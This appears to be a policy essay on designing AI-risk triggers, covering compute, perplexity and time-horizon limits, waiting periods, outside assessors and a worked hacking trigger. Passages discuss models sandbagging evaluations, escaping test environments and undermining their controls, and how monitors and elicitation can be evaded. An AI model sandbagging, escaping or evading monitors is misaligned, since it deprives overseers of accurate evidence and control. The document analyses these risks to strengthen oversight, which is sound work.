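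Pistillo proposes a more systematic version, which would replace each company's own thresholds with a standard list of *precursory capabilities*, the component skills that make up a dangerous ability. In hacking, these might include finding an unknown flaw, writing an attack that uses it and moving through a network unnoticed. Bodies such as the International Organization for Standardization would agree on the list, perhaps from a first draft by the Frontier Model Forum. Everyone could then compare companies on the same scale. The component skills would also appear before the full ability.

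A list of component skills can overstate the risk from a model that has every skill but fails to combine them over a long attack, and understate the risk from a model that succeeds by a route not on the list. Standards bodies also work slowly because they need consensus, while models beat many biology tests within months.

### Expiry dates

A trigger could include an expiry date for its test, or conditions that retire the test sooner, such as leaked questions or scores bunched near the top. This would prevent a saturated test from setting off uninformative alarms.

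What happens after a test expires matters more than the expiry date. If no trigger applies after that, a developer gains by letting the test expire and being slow to write another. Anthropic's missing biology test of 2023 shows how long a gap can last. It would be safer to treat every new model as having met the trigger until a replacement test is ready. The developer would then have a reason to pay for the replacement early, while there was still time to check that it worked.

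### A halt at two months

The forum post *OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* proposes replacing OpenAI's fivefold rule with a single threshold for a model's time horizon, as METR measures it at 50 percent reliability. Development would halt when the time horizon passed two months, and an independent body would do the evaluation. The threshold is roughly the time a good researcher takes to write a paper that a leading conference accepts, although the post describes the figure as somewhat arbitrary.

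The proposal is much clearer than "a superhuman research scientist", and any company's model could take the same test. But it still needs to define a month, since two months of full-time work is about 334 hours and two calendar months are about 1,460. If time horizons double every 3.5 months, as the post estimates, the difference amounts to more than seven months of progress.

METR's tests also can't measure anything that long. They include so few tasks of 16 hours or more that testers have little basis for telling a two-week horizon from a two-month one. At the same rate of doubling, a model's horizon would grow from 16 hours to 334 in about 15 months, and evaluators would be extrapolating for most of that time. Adding longer tasks is slow because someone has to complete each one to find out how long it takes. Timing one person on each of 30 two-month tasks would take five working years.

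A developer could keep a fixed trigger but lower it to a level testers can measure, such as 16 hours. The best models have already passed that level on AISI's hacking tasks when given enough tokens, so a halt would probably have to start immediately. People who want a halt would welcome that, but the trigger would no longer be a future red line. A commenter who appears to speak for the proposal defends a future red line as more politically acceptable than stopping today.

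### Limits on compute

The EU's threshold of 10^25 operations is attractive because it is based on the computing power used to train a model, which elicitation doesn't affect. The developer knows the figure before training starts, and a model can't lower it by sandbagging.

Its weakness is validity, which is getting worse. Caputo (2025) warned in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* that new laws assumed capability would come from ever larger pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, just as companies were turning to other methods. In December 2026 Kaplan wrote that most of the Claude models Anthropic released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, had used fewer than 10^26 operations. According to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), many used considerably fewer, and the figure includes later training as well as pretraining.

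A trigger at 10^26, ten times the EU's figure, would therefore have missed most of a leading developer's models in 2026. A commenter replied to backslashN that the largest models could be exceptions, so the trigger might still have caught the most dangerous ones. A lower threshold would catch more frontier models, but also many harmless ones from other companies, and the threshold would have to keep falling as training methods improved. backslashN also worries about international agreements that depend on monitoring large computing clusters, since smaller, unmonitored clusters may soon be enough to train frontier models.

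### Limits on prediction

Pachocki proposes a limit on perplexity, an intermediate measure between compute and ability. Unlike compute, perplexity reflects better training methods, and testers can measure it without scaffolds or repeated attempts. He thinks progress in predicting text is the main source of surprising new abilities. Based on recent trends, he expects more of them when log-perplexity on OpenAI's test data reaches about 0.68 to 0.70. The milestone for crossing a limit might be a successor to today's methods of monitoring a model's written reasoning.

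Perplexity is awkward to compare across companies because it is usually an average per token, and companies divide text into tokens differently. Suppose two companies' models predict a passage equally well, with a total log-loss of 200. If one company splits the passage into 250 tokens and the other into 300, their models' log-perplexities are 0.80 and 0.67, and only the second crosses a limit of 0.70. Davidmanheim (2026) points out in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI. Dividing by characters instead of tokens would remove this distortion, and Larsen and colleagues think a third party could fairly easily make a shared set of test data.

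They are more worried about cheating. A company could train a very capable model never to produce the letter "Z", which would make its perplexity infinite on any text containing that letter. Auditors would notice that, but they might miss subtler tricks or disagree about whether a new training method counts as a trick. A limit would also let companies keep discovering better methods without using them, so progress could catch up quickly if the limit ended or somebody broke it.

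Kaplan calls loss, another expression of the same measure, an excellent research tool and says it is useful for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining. But loss doesn't reflect later training, and Larsen and colleagues think existing pretrained models may already be good enough to become superhuman AI researchers through later training alone. If so, a model could become dangerous without getting closer to the limit. They still support the proposal as part of a larger set of rules, provided that a reasonable third party decides who has crossed the limit.

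### Waiting periods

In November 2026 Amodei proposed a trigger based on time. After training a frontier model with significantly greater capabilities, a company would have to wait before using it to improve future models. The wait would start at perhaps 60 to 90 days, and a qualified government agency could lengthen it substantially (quoted in Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*). Amodei also wants broader legislation that would block the training or deployment of models that reach certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety and security.

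Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version as an experiment. Parekh (2026) reports in the newsletter post *AI* that staff can still use the model for safety and security work during the wait. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Anthropic also delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to secure its weights and improve alignment.

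Forecasters at the AI Futures Project and researchers using its model have estimated how much time such measures would gain.

| Measure | Estimated delay | Source |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Wait of 60 to 90 days | About 2 months to full automation of AI research; 3.5 to 5 months to automation of nearly all white-collar work | Lifland |
| Wait of 14 days | About 2 weeks and 4 weeks to the same milestones | Lifland |
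| Six-week delay to one pretraining run | 2 to 3 days to dangerous capabilities, probably a slight underestimate | Lifland |

Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, estimate that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by 126 days and a 14-day wait by 37 days. The effect is small because researchers keep using the previous AI model, which is only slightly worse. These figures all depend on the same model of AI progress, so their rough agreement is little evidence that they are right. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers 14 days hopelessly inadequate.

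These estimates leave out one way a wait would help with threshold decisions. Developers often have only days or weeks to test a finished model, and 60 days would let outsiders try better scaffolds and larger budgets before the model helped to build its successor. That would still be too short for a laboratory trial in biology.

The wait also depends on a capability threshold, because somebody has to decide which models have "significantly greater capabilities". A company could release a series of small improvements and argue that none of them qualified. Lifland's estimate assumes that the wait applies to every improvement, which he considers generous. A simpler rule would start the waiting period for every new version that staff use in research, however small the change.

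Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, would remove the condition altogether. Starting in January 2027, companies would spend at most 15 percent of their computing power on making models more capable, and independent auditors would check their accounts. They roughly estimate that this would delay an explosion of AI-driven progress by a year. The plan wouldn't require measuring a model's abilities, but someone would have to sort research by whether it increases them. *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?* (Westover and Sheffield, 2026) adds another safety margin by counting doubtful cases as capabilities research.

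Waiting periods need similar audits. As Lifland (2026) argues in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, a company could evade almost any such limit by doing the forbidden work on unmonitored computers.

### Incidents and oversight

Painter suggests that as tests saturate, triggers may have to rely on how people use models or on incident reports. An incident is hard to dismiss as unrealistic, and it can reveal dangers that nobody thought to test for. By OpenAI's later account, its clearest halt of summer 2026 followed the Hugging Face breach. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing only the final version of a model could not have caught that breach, because it happened much earlier in development.

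An incident trigger, however, responds only after something has gone wrong. That may be acceptable for a contained break-in, but not for an epidemic. A clean record is also weak evidence about rare events. If a model escapes its test environment once in 10,000 tasks, a company that watches 3,000 tasks has about a 74 percent chance of seeing no escape. Companies would also have a reason to call an escape a bug, although Amodei's plan would require them to disclose serious incidents publicly.

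A trigger could instead measure how well a company supervises its models. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes tracking AI's share of AI research, the oversight of AI agents and the allocation of computing power. For example, a rule could require a company to stop giving agents new permissions whenever its monitors covered less than 99 percent of their actions. The company could apply this rule without knowing how capable the agents were. But coverage is weak evidence of quality, because a monitor that reads every action may still fail to recognise a harmful one.

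### An outside body

How well a rule works depends on the people who decide whether its condition holds. Pistillo cites a British government recommendation that thresholds be specific enough that "multiple observers with access to the same information would agree" on whether a model has reached them, but outside observers usually lack that information.

OpenAI took a step towards providing it on 16 November 2026, when its *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organisations that would work inside the company: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will spend four months investigating whether models try to undermine the controls on themselves or their successors. The team will look at training, evaluations and internal use, and may publicly explain the limits on its work. Transluce's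 *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week, on-site review of OpenAI's own alignment tests.

This falls short of the employee-like access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported that the pilot appeared much more restrictive. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) welcomed the choice of assessors but agreed that the pilot did not meet the pledge. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported that the limits might prevent Apollo from reaching a definite finding.

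The right to describe such limits is still useful. METR had a similar right at Anthropic, so readers of its redacted assessment at least knew what kind of evidence was missing.

OpenAI says the assessors' job is to evaluate its models' alignment, safeguards and monitoring. The assessors can embarrass the company, but nothing it has announced suggests they will decide whether a model has reached a threshold. Amodei's plan would let the government block releases and internal training through a defined process meant to prevent arbitrary decisions. Lifland supports this but thinks contested judgments are unavoidable given the state of risk assessment. An outside body corrects for a company's interests, but it still has to rely on the same unreliable tests.

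### A complete trigger for hacking

These designs work better together than separately. Suppose a regulator wants to know when a model can take control of an ordinary company's network without human guidance. The following rule combines several of the designs. The figures for the test and its errors are invented.

| Part | Rule |
| --- | --- |
| Test | 200 private tasks on separate systems; half would take an expert more than a working week |
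| Timing | Every three months, and before staff use a new version outside isolated systems |
| Elicitation | A version that does not refuse, with extra training on similar tasks; ten attempts at each task, of which one must succeed |
| Budget | 50 million tokens per attempt, or 1 billion on the longest tasks, then further doublings until one adds less than 2 points |
| Cut-off | 35 percent of the tasks |
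| First response | Within a day, the developer confines the model to isolated systems, monitors all its actions and suspends any release |
| Lifting the response | A panel outside the company decides; the restrictions stay until it does |
| Expiry | After 12 months, or sooner if tasks leak or models from three developers exceed 80 percent; new models then count as having passed |

The cut-off comes from a calculation like the earlier one. Security experts think danger begins at a true ability of about 60 percent, with a standard deviation of 8 points. Retests of older models suggest that even this protocol leaves an average gap of 6 points between measured and true ability, with a standard deviation of 6. With 200 tasks, chance adds a standard deviation of about 3.4 points. The combined standard deviation is √(8² + 6² + 3.4²), or 10.6.

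If a miss is nine times as bad as a false alarm, the allowance for uncertainty is 1.28 × 10.6, or 13.5 points. The regulator starts at 60 and subtracts this allowance and the average gap, which leaves 40.5. It then subtracts 5 points for progress between tests and rounds down to 35.

The developer can get the restrictions lifted in two ways. The first is to show that the model is not dangerous. This requires a second team, with the same access and at least the same budget, to try to use the model to take over realistic networks with active defenders, and to fail. That team must also train the model on worked examples to bring out any ability it is hiding. A lower score on a repeat of the original test does not count. The second way is to accept that the model is dangerous and show that outside experts cannot break its safeguards within a set number of hours.

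At AISI's highest cost of about $60 for 50 million tokens, a billion tokens would cost about $1,200. The basic round would cost at most about $1.3 million, before any further doublings. A frontier developer can afford that, but smaller developers might not be able to, so a public body might have to run the test for them.

### Gaming the trigger

The easiest way for a developer to cheat is to put less effort into elicitation. If careless scaffolding increased the gap from 6 points to 15, a model with a true ability of 60 would still score about 45 and set off the trigger, so the margin allows for considerable carelessness. Cutting the token budget to a twentieth would have a larger effect. If each halving lowered the score by 5.4 points, as in AISI's hypothetical example, the score would fall 23 points, from its usual 54 to 31. The developer would avoid the trigger, but only by breaking a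 rule that an auditor can check in the records.

A developer could also follow the protocol but use a deliberately poor scaffold. To discourage this, the regulator could reward any outside team that beats the developer's score by more than 5 points, and use the higher score. This would require deep access to the model, which few outside teams now have.

The trigger is most vulnerable to a model that deliberately underperforms on the evaluation, because no safety margin can cover that. Training the model on similar tasks should expose much of the hidden ability, if the results of Taylor and colleagues hold for stronger models. Keeping the cut-off secret from the model would help a little, but it would also mean keeping it secret from the public.

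Finally, the developer could try to change the rule. The regulator could apply any change only to models whose training starts afterwards, so that nobody could change the threshold for a model that had just crossed it.

### Saturation and false alarms

Models would eventually pass 35 percent routinely, and the first response would then apply to every new model. Permanent isolation and monitoring during development might be tolerable, since OpenAI accepted similar restrictions for Astra. A permanent ban on release would not be tolerable, so companies would need a way to release models by showing that their safeguards worked. The regulator would also need a harder test for the next level of danger. Timing one expert on each of 100 week-long tasks takes at least 4,000 hours, or about two working years, so the regulator would have to start well before the old test expired.

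Even before that, the trigger would produce many false alarms. A model with a true ability of 45, well below the level where danger is expected, would score 39 on average and set off the trigger about 72 percent of the time. A model with a true ability of 30 would set it off about 6 percent of the time. But the rule would miss only about 0.3 percent of models at 60. If the experts were wrong and danger began at 50, it would miss about 10 percent of models at that level.

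A false alarm lasts until the panel reaches a decision. If that takes three weeks, the developer releases the model three weeks late and its research is somewhat less convenient in the meantime. If it takes six months, competitors may overtake the developer, and security teams can't use the model to repair their systems during that time. The regulator could let vetted defenders use the model early, as OpenAI did with Astra's most advanced hacking abilities. It could also set a deadline for the panel, but the restrictions would have to continue if the panel missed it, because otherwise a developer could escape them by delaying the evidence.

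A halt to all training should have a higher cut-off, because a false alarm would do far more damage. If the regulator considered an unnecessary halt as bad as a missed danger, the cut-off would be 49. That would trigger a halt for only about 7 percent of models with a true ability of 45, but it would miss about 23 percent of those at 60.
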